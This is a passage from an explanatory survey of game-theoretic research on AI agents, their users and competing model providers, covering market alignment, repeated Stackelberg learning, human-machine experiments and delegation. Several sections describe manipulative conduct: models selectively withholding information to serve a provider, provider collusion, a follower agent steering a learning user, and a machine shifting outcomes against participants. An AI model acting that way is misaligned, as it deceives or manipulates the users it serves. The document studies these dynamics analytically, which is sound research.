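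They also compared nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys with individual people's answers. In samples of 50 people from each of four surveys, the best combination of models consistently came closer to people's answers than the best single model did.

These tests measure average error, while the condition limits the error for every action and state. As with a single agent, a small average error can hide a large disagreement about the option that matters. This gap is less serious for a user who picks one model, because the proof for that case needs the condition only for outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or under the aligned rule. In the moral test, the same language model played both the user and the providers, which probably made the user's scores easier to reproduce.

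Collina and colleagues then simulated the competition in small games with up to six providers. Each provider started with the signal that would be best for it without competitors, and the providers took turns improving their offers. The user's utility sometimes equalled the theoretical bound but never fell below it. Adding a second provider often raised the user's utility significantly, so a market may not need many companies to help users. Each simulated provider had a table of payoffs and searched for its best response, and real companies may be much worse at finding theirs.

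### Many users who want different things

A real provider serves many people, whose interests may conflict. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of market. In a personalised market, a provider can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with accounts and memory might. In an anonymous market, every user gets the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download.

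The main condition, Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. First, each provider's utility must be approximately a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action. Second, each user's utility must be close to a constant plus a weighted sum of the providers' terms for that user, with no negative weights. A company would meet the first part if its utility were the number of people who buy its product, with some customers counting more than others.

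In every equilibrium of a personalised market that meets this condition, every user gets close to the payoff they would get from a perfectly aligned model. The proof applies the earlier argument to one user at a time, since a provider can improve its offer to one person without changing what it tells anyone else. The result still holds when the market includes providers outside the group that meets the condition.

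The guarantee is weaker for users to whom the providers give little weight. If the providers' utilities differ from a sum of separate terms by up to some error, a user's possible loss is proportional to that error divided by the weight that the relevant providers give the user. The aligned model in the comparison also has only the information that every provider in the group has. If one company has a far better model than the rest, competition guarantees users only advice as good as the others could give.

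#### What goes wrong without personalisation

In an anonymous market, the same condition can hold exactly while users get almost nothing. In a numerical illustration of a construction from the paper, two users must each identify which of 20 equally likely states is true. A correct answer is worth 1 to them, declining to answer is worth 0.1, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 answers correctly and 0.75 if user 2 declines. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped.

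If both providers stay silent, a guess is worth 0.05 to a user and declining is worth 0.1, so both users decline and each provider gets 0.75. A provider that revealed the state would reveal it to both users, and its payoff would drop to 0.25, so staying silent is an equilibrium. With personalisation, provider 1 would inform only user 1, provider 2 would inform only user 2, and both users would get 1.

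Users in an anonymous market need a stronger condition. Collina and colleagues show that these users again do nearly as well as with an aligned model if the models can reveal everything they know and some group of providers meets two requirements: each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user has weight in at least one of those sums. If a model can't reveal everything in the available rounds, it can use its opening round to ask what kind of user it is talking to. This restores much of the benefit of personalisation, and users have no reason to lie.

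In an anonymous market, a new user can still make an existing user worse off. In one example, a provider fully informs its only user, who gets a payoff of 1. Another user then arrives with the same preferences, but the provider would prefer that this user not act. The provider now prefers to reveal nothing to anyone, and the original user's payoff falls to 2/3. In a personalised market, the guarantees for existing users still hold whenever a new user arrives.

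The stronger condition also fits survey data less well than the weaker one, with errors roughly 40% larger. In this data, demographic groups stood for users and language models for providers. Combinations of models approximated each group's opinions fairly well, though some groups were harder to match than others.

Personalisation benefits users only if providers compete. A single provider that knew each user well could send each one the selective signal that earned the provider the most profit.

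### When competition fails

#### Providers with the same bias

Suppose a second company with the same payoffs as the seller replaces the rival in the accounting example. Both companies get about 1.9 if the user relies on the lax test and 1.6 if the user relies on a strict one. Neither will offer the user anything better than the lax test, so the user still gets 0.7. The smallest possible ε is now 1, because any weighted average of the two companies' payoffs still contains the full bonus of 2 for a purchase, and the best constant can only halve that error. V − 2ε is then −1, which guarantees nothing because the user never gets less than 0.

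Bias shared across providers is probably the most serious problem in practice. AI companies train on similar data, ask people similar questions about which answers they prefer, and mostly benefit when people use their products more. The film test gives a hint of such a bias. If the 100 versions had made independent errors that averaged out to zero, their simple average should have been very accurate, but it did worse than the best single version. Adding another provider helps most when its bias differs from the biases of those already in the market.

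#### Collusion

The theorems assume that each provider acts alone. If there is one user and the convex-hull condition holds exactly, the providers with positive weights cannot all gain by agreeing to serve the user badly. Their weighted average payoff falls whenever the user's payoff does, so at least one of them must lose.

A side payment can change this. Suppose the rival gains 6 from a lost sale. If both companies hide whether the program is suitable, the seller's payoff falls from 1.6 to 0.7, while the rival's rises from 5.2 to 6.7. The rival could pay the seller 1 to hide this information, and both would be better off. The user would then get 0.7 instead of 1, although the convex-hull condition still holds exactly.

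With many users, providers may not even need payments. In the example with 20 states, each provider gets 0.25 when competition forces both to inform their favoured users, but 0.75 when both stay silent. Both could gain by agreeing not to personalise their models. A ban on personalisation, perhaps to protect privacy, could have the same effect.

#### Users who cannot compare models

A better offer attracts users only if they can tell that it is better, but small mistakes in judgement do limited damage. If a user switches only when another model would improve their payoff by more than d, the same proof guarantees V minus the larger of d and 2ε.

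Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose a user compares two models in the example with the risky product and takes their advice at face value. The model that looks for good features finds one 75% of the time and seems to improve the decision by 0.5 each time, so it appears to be worth 0.375 on average. The model that looks for bad features mentions a good one only when both are good, so it appears to be worth 0.125. In fact, the first model is worth nothing to this user and the second is worth 0.5, so competition for such users would reward the useless model.

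Some evidence suggests that people struggle with these comparisons. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, participants chose the better of two agents no more reliably than chance. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, few people could identify the books a chatbot was secretly promoting. An employer or a consumer organisation could compare models on behalf of many users, but it would have to measure how users' decisions turned out rather than how much they liked the advice.

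A comparison is also valid only until the model changes. A provider could win users with a good model and then replace it with one that served them worse. Collina and colleagues note that commitment fits current models, whose parameters are fixed, better than future agents that change as they interact with people. Users of such agents would have to keep testing them, or have a contract that holds the provider to the behaviour the users chose.

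## Can a user reach the Stackelberg payoff by learning from repeated use?

A user has to know how the agent will respond to each instruction to choose the best one. A new user of a chatbot rarely knows this, but can find out by trying different prompts. If the chatbot always behaves the same way, the user only has to search for the best prompt. If the chatbot adapts to the user, early replies may be a poor guide to what the same prompt will produce later.

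### Regret in a repeated game

Donahue and colleagues model this situation as a Stackelberg game that lasts for T rounds. In each round:

- The leader chooses an action a, such as a style of prompt.
- The follower sees a and chooses an action b, such as a style of response.
- Each player receives a reward, which is its average payoff for that pair of actions plus random noise.

The average payoffs, u(a, b) for the leader and v(a, b) for the follower, lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each player sees only its own reward, so the user doesn't learn how well a reply served the agent's objective, and the agent doesn't learn how useful the reply was to the user. Neither player can commit to a mixed strategy.

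A player's regret over T rounds is T times a benchmark payoff per round, minus the player's expected total payoff. If regret grows in proportion to T, the player falls short of the benchmark by a constant average amount per round, however long the game lasts. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. For example, regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

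The obvious benchmark for the leader is the Stackelberg payoff. When the agent's behaviour is fixed, each prompt has a fixed average payoff, and standard learning methods reach this benchmark with regret that grows roughly as √T over T uses. Learning can still take many trials. Suppose a user scores answers from 0 to 1, each prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and one prompt is better than another by 0.1 on average. The user has to try each prompt about 70 times before the expected difference between their average scores is twice its standard error.

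### Why some player must lose

When both players are learning, the Stackelberg benchmark can be unattainable. Donahue and colleagues prove this with two games that differ in a single payoff. The table combines the two games. The leader's payoff is listed first, and s is a very small positive number.

| | b1 | b2 in the first game | b2 in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6, s | 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 2s |
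| a2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In the first game, the follower's best response to a1 is b1, so the leader commits to a1. The Stackelberg benchmarks are 0.6 for the leader and s for the follower. In the second game, the follower answers a1 with b2, which would leave the leader with 0.2. The leader therefore commits to a2, and the benchmarks are 0.5 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower.

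Suppose there are T = 10,000 rounds and s = 0.005. The follower's payoff from a1 with b2 then differs by 0.01 between the two games. Even if the players played that pair in all 10,000 rounds, the follower's average reward would have a standard error of 0.01, so they could not reliably tell which game they were in.

Players who can't tell the games apart must behave the same way in both. Let q be the share of rounds in which they play a1 with b1. In the first game, the leader gets at most 0.5 in every other round, so it loses at least 0.1(1 − q) per round against the benchmark. In the second, the follower gets almost nothing from a1 with b1, so it loses about 0.6q per round. Whatever q is, one of these losses is at least about 0.086. Real players would get some hint of which game they were in, which lowers this figure. But Donahue and colleagues prove that if s shrinks in proportion to 1/√T,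 some player's loss per round in one of the games stays above a positive constant. This holds for any two learning methods, and even for a single program that chooses both actions and sees both rewards.

The theorem shows that for any number of rounds, there is a game too finely balanced to learn in that time, but it doesn't rule out a user learning to handle a particular agent. If s stayed at 0.005, for example, about 90,000 trials of a1 with b2 would make the difference between the games three times its standard error.

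The trouble arises because, after a1, the follower's payoff barely depends on which reply it gives, but the leader's payoff changes by 0.4. The 2ε + δ bound on the leader's loss is weak here because u and v are far apart.

### A benchmark that allows for mistakes

Donahue and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark that tolerates small errors by the other player. Let τ be the largest error it tolerates. For each error δ between 0 and τ, suppose that the follower may give any reply within δ of its best. The leader's benchmark is the lowest value, over all these δ, of

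- the highest payoff the leader can guarantee against such a follower, plus δ.

The added δ limits how far the benchmark falls, since tolerating a larger error also raises the target.

The follower's benchmark is defined similarly. For each δ, a leader action counts as plausibly the leader's best if some reply within δ of the follower's best gives the leader at least the payoff the leader could guarantee, minus δ. The benchmark is the lowest payoff the follower could get by responding optimally to one of these actions, plus δ, again minimised over δ. If τ is at least s, the benchmarks for the two games are as follows.

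| | Leader: Stackelberg | Leader: tolerant | Follower: Stackelberg | Follower: tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 0.6 | 0.5 + s | s | s |
| Second game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3s |

The players can now do well without knowing which game they are in. If they always play a2 with b1, the leader gets 0.5 and the follower gets 0.6. The only shortfall is the leader's loss of s per round in the first game, which adds up to 50 over 10,000 rounds.

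But a user who meets this benchmark may still be well below the Stackelberg payoff. In the first game, the leader could stay 0.1 below it forever with hardly any regret. In the second game, the follower's target falls from 0.6 to almost zero. Low regret here means a player has done about as well as it could safely count on, given that the other player makes mistakes.

### Why the leader should wait

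Even this easier benchmark is out of reach if the leader learns too early. The next game is another example from Donahue and colleagues.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| a2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Both players like a1 with b1 best. Suppose each tries all its options equally often and then sticks with the one that earned the most. While the follower is still alternating between b1 and b2, the leader averages 0.4 from a1 and 0.45 from a2, so it settles on a2. The follower later settles on b1. From then on, each gets 0.1 less per round than it would from a1 with b1, and 0.1 less than its tolerant benchmark.

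The leader can fix this by trying every action many times, ignoring those results, and starting to learn only after the follower has had time to find good replies. For a user, this means not giving up on a style of prompt because of its first few answers, when the agent is still adapting.

The length of the wait involves a tradeoff. Waiting for E rounds can cost the leader up to E. By then the follower's errors are of the order of 1/√E, and errors of that size can cost about T/√E over the rest of the game. The total is lowest when E is of the order of T^(2/3). Donahue and colleagues prove that a leader who waits and a follower whose errors shrink fast enough both have regret of at most the order of

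- (leader's actions × follower's actions × log T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

With ten prompts and ten styles of response, this formula gives 0.88 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.11 after a million, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee is almost useless to someone who uses a chatbot 1,000 times. But it covers the worst case, and many users may learn much faster.

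No pair of learning methods can improve on T^(2/3) in every game. The proof uses another two games that are hard to tell apart, this time with s on the order of T^(−1/3).

| | b1 | b2 in the first game | b2 in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 + s, s | 0, 0 | 0, 2s |
| a2 | 0.5, 3s | 0.5, 3s | 0.5, 3s |

With a million rounds and s = 0.01, the players need to play a1 with b2 about 10,000 times to tell the games apart, which lowers the leader's total payoff by about 5,000. If they don't, they must behave alike in both games, and one player loses at least two thirds of s per round in one of them, or about 6,700 in total. A person learning alone can drop a bad option after a few tries, but these players need a precise estimate of a terrible outcome, because whether a1 is safe depends on whether the follower would respond with b2.

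Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, found a similar problem with UCB, a popular learning method that always picks the action whose average payoff could plausibly be the highest, given the results so far. When both players use UCB, the leader's regret can grow in proportion to T, because the leader may reject an action before the follower has learned to answer it well. Yu and Chen show that a different method leads the players to the Stackelberg outcome if the leader keeps choosing actions at random in a small share of rounds. How long this takes depends on the game, because for each leader action the follower needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/g², where g is the smallest gap between its best and second-best replies. In the first pair of games above, g is 0.005 and 1/g² is 40,000.

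### When learning can be faster

In all the hard games, some outcomes are worth almost the same to the follower but very different amounts to the leader. Donahue and colleagues measure this mismatch with a number L, the largest factor by which the difference between two outcomes for one player exceeds the difference between the same outcomes for the other. If L is 2, outcomes that differ by 0.1 for the user differ by between 0.05 and 0.2 for the agent. In the first pair of games, with s = 0.005, L is 80.

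If L has a fixed upper limit, both players can achieve regret against the original Stackelberg benchmark that grows roughly as √T. The leader's regret is proportional to L and the follower's to L². The leader can start learning at once because small errors by the follower now have only small effects, but it must know an upper limit on L. With ten actions each and L = 1, the formula gives the leader a regret of about 0.04 per round after a million rounds, again leaving out an unspecified constant.

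A user can learn to reach the Stackelberg payoff quickly even when the players rank outcomes differently. If v = 1 − u, their interests are exactly opposed and the payoff is low, but L is only 1, so learning is still quick. Learning is harder when the agent ignores something the user cares about. The agent is then indifferent between outcomes that differ only in that feature, so L is infinite. Such incomplete objectives can also cause large losses for a user who already knows the agent.

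Regret of √T is also possible in every game if the benchmark allows for a player's own errors as well as the other player's. Such a benchmark may be too easy to meet. In the game where the leader learned too early, the players' benchmarks would drop from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.3, which are the payoffs they got after their mistake.

### When one player knows more

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) reports earlier work showing that a leader who already knows the follower's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg payoff against a follower with low regret, under mild assumptions about the game. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* relates the leader's shortfall to the follower's learning speed. If the follower's regret after T rounds is R, the leader can keep its average shortfall to the order of √(R/T). With R = √T, that is about 0.1 after 10,000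 rounds, ignoring constants.

The leader can sometimes do much better than the Stackelberg payoff if the follower favours whichever reply has earned the most on average so far. A more careful follower also checks whether it would have earned more by replacing one reply with another every time it used the first. If no such replacement would have gained the follower much, the leader's possible advantage over the Stackelberg payoff shrinks to zero.

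The follower can also exploit a leader who is still learning. Yu and Chen give this example.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| a2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The follower's best response to either action is b1, so the leader should commit to a1, which gives the leader 0.3 and the follower 0.1. Suppose instead that the follower answers a1 with b2 and a2 with b1. The leader then gets 0.1 from a1 and 0.2 from a2, and learns to play a2. This raises the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the leader's from 0.3 to 0.2. The follower loses only 0.05 each time the leader tries a1. A leader who sees only their own rewards can't detect this strategy, because they would get the same rewards from a follower that really preferred b2 after a1.

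To plan this, the follower has to know that the leader will prefer a2 once a1 looks bad. Yu and Chen also design a version for a follower that learns the leader's payoffs from noisy observations. An AI agent might already know these payoffs, since users tell it what they want. Yu and Chen show what a follower designed to manipulate could gain, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Still, a user can't rule that out from their own experience alone.

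### Paying the follower

A leader can also influence what the follower learns by paying it. *Stackelberg Learning with Outcome-based Payment* studies a leader who commits to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome, in a game where the players' actions can change the situation they face next. It finds that even when both players have the same rewards, learning can require a great deal of data without payments but be efficient with them. Shared rewards made the one-shot game easy, but they may not be enough when the players still have to discover the best outcome. When the players' rewards differ, finding the leader's best plan is computationally intractable even if the leader knows the game.

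Payments can also substitute for commitment. In the first example of a Stackelberg game, the leader got 2 from simultaneous play and 3 from committing to D. If two learning programs play that game simultaneously, the leader can promise to pay the follower 1.5 whenever the leader's program plays U. The payment is larger than the 1 gained by playing U instead of D, so the leader's program learns to play D and the follower's learns to play R. Once both programs have settled, the leader gets 3 and pays nothing. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that players can have an incentive to use such payments when their Stackelberg outcome is better for them than the Nash equilibrium.

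Two businesses whose agents trade with each other could write such a promise into a contract. A person with a chatbot subscription has no obvious way to pay the model for individual answers, so they may have to give up something else to influence it.

### How far ahead must a user look?

Shirali calculates when that sacrifice is worthwhile for a user of a recommendation algorithm. In the earlier music example, the user decides deliberately whether to accept an item, but then listens on impulse, staying with the distracting singer for 10 minutes and with calm music for only 4.

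Suppose that each calm piece is worth 10 to this user and each of the singer's songs is worth 8. If most other users want the singer, the algorithm starts with the singer. Refusing a song costs the user 8 now, but reveals their type, and the algorithm then switches to calm music, which is worth 2 more at every later step. The user's planning horizon H is the total weight they give to the present and all future steps, counting the present as 1. For example, a user who values each step at 80% of the one before has an H of 5. Refusing is worthwhile if

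- H > r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)],

where r is the value of an item to the user. Here the critical horizon is 5. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, it would be 20, because the user would give up almost as much now for a much smaller gain later.

A user with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the songs and loses 2 at every step, while one who looks further ahead loses 8 once. Users don't need foresight if enough others share their taste, because the algorithm then plays calm music from the start.

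Now add the button for showing disinterest, which costs the user a little effort, c, to press. Only users who want calm music have a reason to press it, so pressing it reveals their type at once. They no longer have to refuse every song by the singer, although they must still accept fewer than 40% of them. If the cost is small, the critical horizon becomes

- [r(calm) − (0.4 × r(singer) − c)] / [r(calm) − r(singer)].

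With c = 0.2, the critical horizon is 3.5 steps instead of 5. The user now gives up about 60% of a song worth 8, plus the cost of pressing the button, for a total loss of 5. A gain of 2 per step recovers that loss in 2.5 later steps. When the singer's songs are worth 9.5, the button shortens the critical horizon from 20 steps to 12.8.

Shirali suggests the same conflict could arise with a chatbot that charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation while an engineer wants a quick answer, but the company earns more from long conversations. The model assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. It leaves open whether real people plan this way.

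### How people learn to lead a machine

Some experiments have tested whether people discover the advantage of leading. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people play continuous games against a machine. Participants chose a number with a mouse or touchscreen, and the machine responded with its own number. The two numbers determined a cost for each side. Participants had to keep a bar showing their own cost as short as possible, but they did not see the machine's choices.

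In the first experiment, 20 people played against a machine that kept adjusting its number to improve its own payoff. The researchers tested seven adjustment speeds, twice each and in random order. With the slowest machine, people ended up close to the Nash equilibrium. With the fastest, they ended up close to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, and their payoffs were higher.

When the machine adapts slowly, its action appears fixed, so people find the best reply to that action. When it adapts quickly, it has already responded by the time people see their payoff. The payoff therefore reflects the machine's response, so people can find the best commitment by trial and error without knowing the machine's objective.

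Isa, Wu and other members of the same group (2024) repeated this with more participants and more complex choices in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. They recruited people in the United States and Britain through an online platform and tested three versions of the game with 30 people each. In the main version, participants moved a cursor in two dimensions to shrink a circle that represented their cost. Each person played four 25-second trials at each of five speeds, and the researchers randomly flipped the axes so that people couldn't memorise the answer.

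The Nash equilibrium was at −0.25 on both axes and the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.25. People's median choices were close to the Nash equilibrium at a speed of 0.001, near zero at 0.01 and close to the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. Calculated from the published parameters, a participant's cost is about 0.20 at the Nash equilibrium, −0.06 at the Stackelberg equilibrium and −0.85 at their ideal outcome. Learning to lead therefore gave people only about a quarter of the cost reduction they would have had at their ideal outcome.

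The machine did best at the middle speed, 0.01, where both players' choices were near zero, the machine's ideal outcome. A designer may therefore be able to influence the outcome by controlling how fast an agent adapts, without changing the agent's objective.

A more informative display made people worse at leading. Another 30 participants saw a grid of dots shaded to show their cost at nearby positions. Their choices moved towards the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle speed their costs rose. The grid was accurate only if the machine stayed where it was, so it encouraged people to ignore how the machine would respond.

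The participants had a much easier task than a chatbot user does. In the main version, they had only two numbers to choose and saw their exact cost updated 60 times a second, or 1,500 times in a single trial. Someone comparing prompts has to wait for each answer, can misjudge its quality, and has far more options to try. The researchers also assigned the participants' cost, so participants never had to work out what they wanted.

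#### When the machine learns to lead

Chasnov and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 20 new participants in each. The machine now followed a rule that tied its number to the person's, and changed the rule between trials. In the first experiment, it estimated how people responded to its rule and used that estimate to choose its best rule. People adapted in turn, and the outcome shifted in their favour and against the machine. The shift was statistically significant for the rules but not for the choices.

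In the last experiment, the machine tried two slightly different rules in each pair of trials and moved towards the one that gave it the lower cost. People still responded well to each rule, but the outcome moved from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium to the machine's ideal, and people's costs rose. By the end, the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, though with 20 people a small difference could have gone undetected. The final rules still differed significantly from the predicted ones.

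The machine had no information about people's costs and did not try to infer them, but it took control of the game by comparing whole rules by their effect on its own cost. Yu and Chen argue that a follower who sees only its own rewards can't manipulate the leader and should give its best response. That may be true of a follower that learns the best reply to each action separately, but it was not true of this machine. Chasnov and colleagues, who published the work in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, suggest that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about rules too, although the machine could then reason one level further. They did not see this escalation in the experiments, where participants could not see the machine's moves.

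## Should an agent share its user's objective exactly when it faces other agents?

An agent that deals with other people's agents affects its user through its own choices and through how the other agents respond to them. In most of the results so far, a gap between the agent's objective and the user's could only hurt the user. When rivals can see the gap, it can also work as a commitment, and the user may do better with an agent whose objective differs slightly from their own.

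Thomas Schelling made this point about people in 1960. Extortionists can make their threats believable by sending thugs or sadists to collect the money, because a sadist will carry out a threat even after it has failed, when the extortionist would see no point in doing so. John Vickers applied the idea to companies in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985, reprinted 1989). In his example, firm A is considering entering a market that firm B monopolises. Entry is profitable only if B doesn't fight it. Once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating A than by fighting, so A will enter if B maximises profit. But if B's owner has hired a manager who is known to enjoy price wars, A stays out, and the owner keeps the monopoly without having to fight a price war.

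### A duopoly in which owners choose their agents' objectives

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each lets an agent choose its output. If the agents choose q₁ and q₂, price minus unit cost is 12 − q₁ − q₂, so firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂).

If both agents maximise profit and choose at the same time, firm 1's best response is (12 − q₂)/2 and firm 2's is (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 4. Price minus cost is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

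Now let owner 1 add a bonus of s₁ per unit to its agent's objective, and owner 2 a bonus of s₂. Agent 1 maximises q₁(12 + s₁ − q₁ − q₂), so its best response rises to (12 + s₁ − q₂)/2. Solving the two best responses together gives

- q₁ = (12 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3,
- q₂ = (12 + 2s₂ − s₁)/3,
- price minus cost = (12 − s₁ − s₂)/3.

The bonus steers the agent but does not change what the owner cares about, which is still output times price minus cost. Owner 1 therefore maximises (12 + 2s₁ − s₂)(12 − s₁ − s₂)/9, and the best bonus is

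- s₁ = (12 − s₂)/4.

If owner 2 gives no bonus, owner 1 should set s₁ = 3. The firms then produce 6 and 3 and earn 18 and 9. This is the Stackelberg outcome, because a firm that could commit to its output directly would expect the reply (12 − q₁)/2, earn q₁(12 − q₁)/2, and choose q₁ = 6. If both owners choose bonuses, each sets s = (12 − s)/4, so s = 2.4.

| Bonuses | Outputs | Price minus cost | Profits |
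|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 and none | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 2.4 and none | 5.6 and 3.2 | 3.2 | 17.92 and 10.24 |
| 2.4 and 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if neither gave a bonus, but if only one owner drops the bonus, that owner's profit falls from 11.52 to 10.24. The bonuses benefit customers, who get more of the product at a lower price.

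Fershtman and Judd derived this result in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) for managers whose pay depends on a mix of profit and sales revenue. Such a manager acts as if each unit cost less to make than it does, which has the same effect as a bonus per unit. Their formulas give the last row of the table exactly.

### When the best distortion changes sign

The bonus helps because a rival that expects more output from firm 1 produces less itself. When firms compete on price, a rival that expects a higher price raises its own, so each owner wants an agent that is less eager to sell. Suppose each firm sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, with prices measured above cost. Profit-maximising agents set a price of 4, and each firm earns 32. If each owner can charge its agent a fee per unit sold, each sets the fee at about 0.55, which raises prices to 4.36 and each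 firm's profit to 33.3. Both owners gain from their agents' distorted objectives, while customers pay higher prices.

The best bonus also depends on the number of rivals. In the output game, it is 2.4 with two or three firms, 1.07 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred. A monopolist gives no bonus because it has no rival to influence. Fershtman and Judd prove more generally that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. A user whose agent is one of thousands of small buyers therefore has little reason to distort the agent's objective to influence the others.

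If owners can dictate output directly, owner 1 can order its agent to produce exactly 4. No bonus given to the other agent can change that output, and the other owner's best choice is also 4. The outcome with profits of 16 is then an equilibrium again, although the one with profits of 11.52 remains an equilibrium too. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners would settle on the better of the two if they knew the state of the market in advance. When demand is uncertain, a fixed order prevents the agent from using what it can learn about demand, so owners have a reason to give objectives instead.

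### Must the rival see the objective?

In the output game, a secret bonus lowers the owner's profit. If the rival expects no bonus and produces 4, an agent with a bonus of 3 produces 5.5, and its owner earns 13.75 instead of 16. The extra output benefits the owner only if it leads the rival to produce less.

A bonus that the owner can secretly withdraw is no better. If the rival has seen the bonus of 3 and produces 3, the owner could quietly tell the agent to maximise profit. The agent would then produce 4.5, and the owner would earn 20.25 instead of 18. A rival that foresees this will ignore the bonus and produce 4. The bonus therefore works only if the rival observes the agent's objective and believes it will still be in force when the agent acts.

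Fershtman and Judd argue that these assumptions are reasonable for managers because their contracts rarely change and rivals would learn their incentives through repeated play. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that rivals cannot see could still work as a commitment. He found that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort, but that it may when these conditions fail.

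An AI agent's private instructions don't meet the conditions well, because the user can rewrite a prompt in seconds and the other side normally never sees it. A widely used model with well-known behavior comes closer to meeting them, since rivals can test it and an individual user cannot retrain it. A user might then commit by choosing which agent to use rather than by instructing it, much as the extortionist does by choosing whom to send.

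Delegates can also help players cooperate. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, later work by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai established partial folk theorems for games that people play once through delegates. A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones, can be equilibria.

### Misreporting to an agent that learns

Repeated play can replace a visible contract. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each report preferences once to their own learning agent. The agents then play the same game against each other many times, and each keeps its regret low under the preferences it was given. Each user's payoff is the long-run average under their true preferences. The users are therefore playing a second game through their reports, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. They ask when truthful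 reporting is a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game.

An agent that faces other agents should not always share its user's objective exactly. Each agent ends up with a good response to what the others do, but it doesn't take into account that their behaviour depends on how it plays.

A user can exploit this in the opening game with four outcomes, where U gave the leader more than D against either column, simultaneous play gave the leader 2, and the best mixed commitment gave 3.5. Kolumbus and Nisan use a game with the same payoffs for the leader. Suppose the user overstates the payoff from D with L as 5 instead of 1. The user's agent no longer always prefers U, and the only equilibrium of the reported game is mixed. The user's agent plays U half the time, which makes the other agent indifferent between L and R. The other agent plays L a quarter of the time, which makes the user's agent indifferent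 between U and D. The user's true average payoff is 3. Larger overstatements reduce the share of L towards zero and bring the true payoff arbitrarily close to 3.5, the Stackelberg payoff, even though neither agent commits to anything.

The other user can also misreport. By reporting that L is almost as good as R after D, they push the first agent towards playing D nearly all the time, and the first user's payoff approaches 3. With the second player's payoffs in Kolumbus and Nisan's version, both users end up better off than if both had told the truth.

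The duopoly belongs to their second class of games. If each firm can misreport its production cost to its own agent, understating that cost by 3 per unit has the same effect as a bonus of 3. Kolumbus and Nisan's numerical example is this duopoly in smaller units and leads to the same prisoner's dilemma. However, a firm with much lower costs than its competitor may be able to gain by understating them so far that the competitor stops producing.

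In the third class, the players have opposed interests, as in matching pennies. Suppose the row player wins 2 instead of 1 when both choose the first side, and the column player wins 3 instead of 1 in one of the cases where the sides differ. If both users report honestly, their payoffs are 1/5 and 1/3. If only the row player misreports, giving the 2 as a 1, their payoff rises to 1/3 because the column player's agent then chooses the first side more often. But when both users choose their reports strategically, their payoffs return to 1/5 and 1/3.

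| Type of game | Result when both users report strategically | When truth-telling survives |
|---|---|---|
| One player has a dominant strategy | Both can gain, as in the example | Only if that player's Stackelberg outcome is the same as the honest one |
| Duopoly with linear demand and costs | Both lose if both keep producing and either misreports | If one firm produces nothing under honest reports, or both have zero costs |
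| Two-by-two games with opposed interests | Same payoffs as under honesty | If the equilibrium is the same when the players swap roles |

The first row assumes that users can misreport enough of their payoffs. In a companion paper on repeated auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best to report honestly to their agents when the winner pays their own bid, but not when the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid in person, by contrast, do best to bid honestly only in the second kind of auction.

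These results don't require the objective to be visible, but they do require time, because the rival's agent never sees the report and has to learn to respond to the behaviour the report causes. In a simulation of the game with opposed interests, the agents' average play was close to equilibrium after 50,000 rounds. Bidding programs that compete for advertising slots might play that often. An agent that negotiates one house purchase will not, so its user cannot count on the other side learning from its behaviour.

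### What should a negotiating agent believe about its user?

A simple bargaining rule shows how misreporting can benefit a user even in a single deal, and why it is risky. Suppose two agents set the price halfway between the value and the cost that their users report. The buyer values an item at 100, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 40 or 70. If the seller reports honestly, the buyer's options are as follows.

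| Value the buyer reports | Gain if cost is 40 | Gain if cost is 70 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 70 | 45 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 60 | No deal | 30 |

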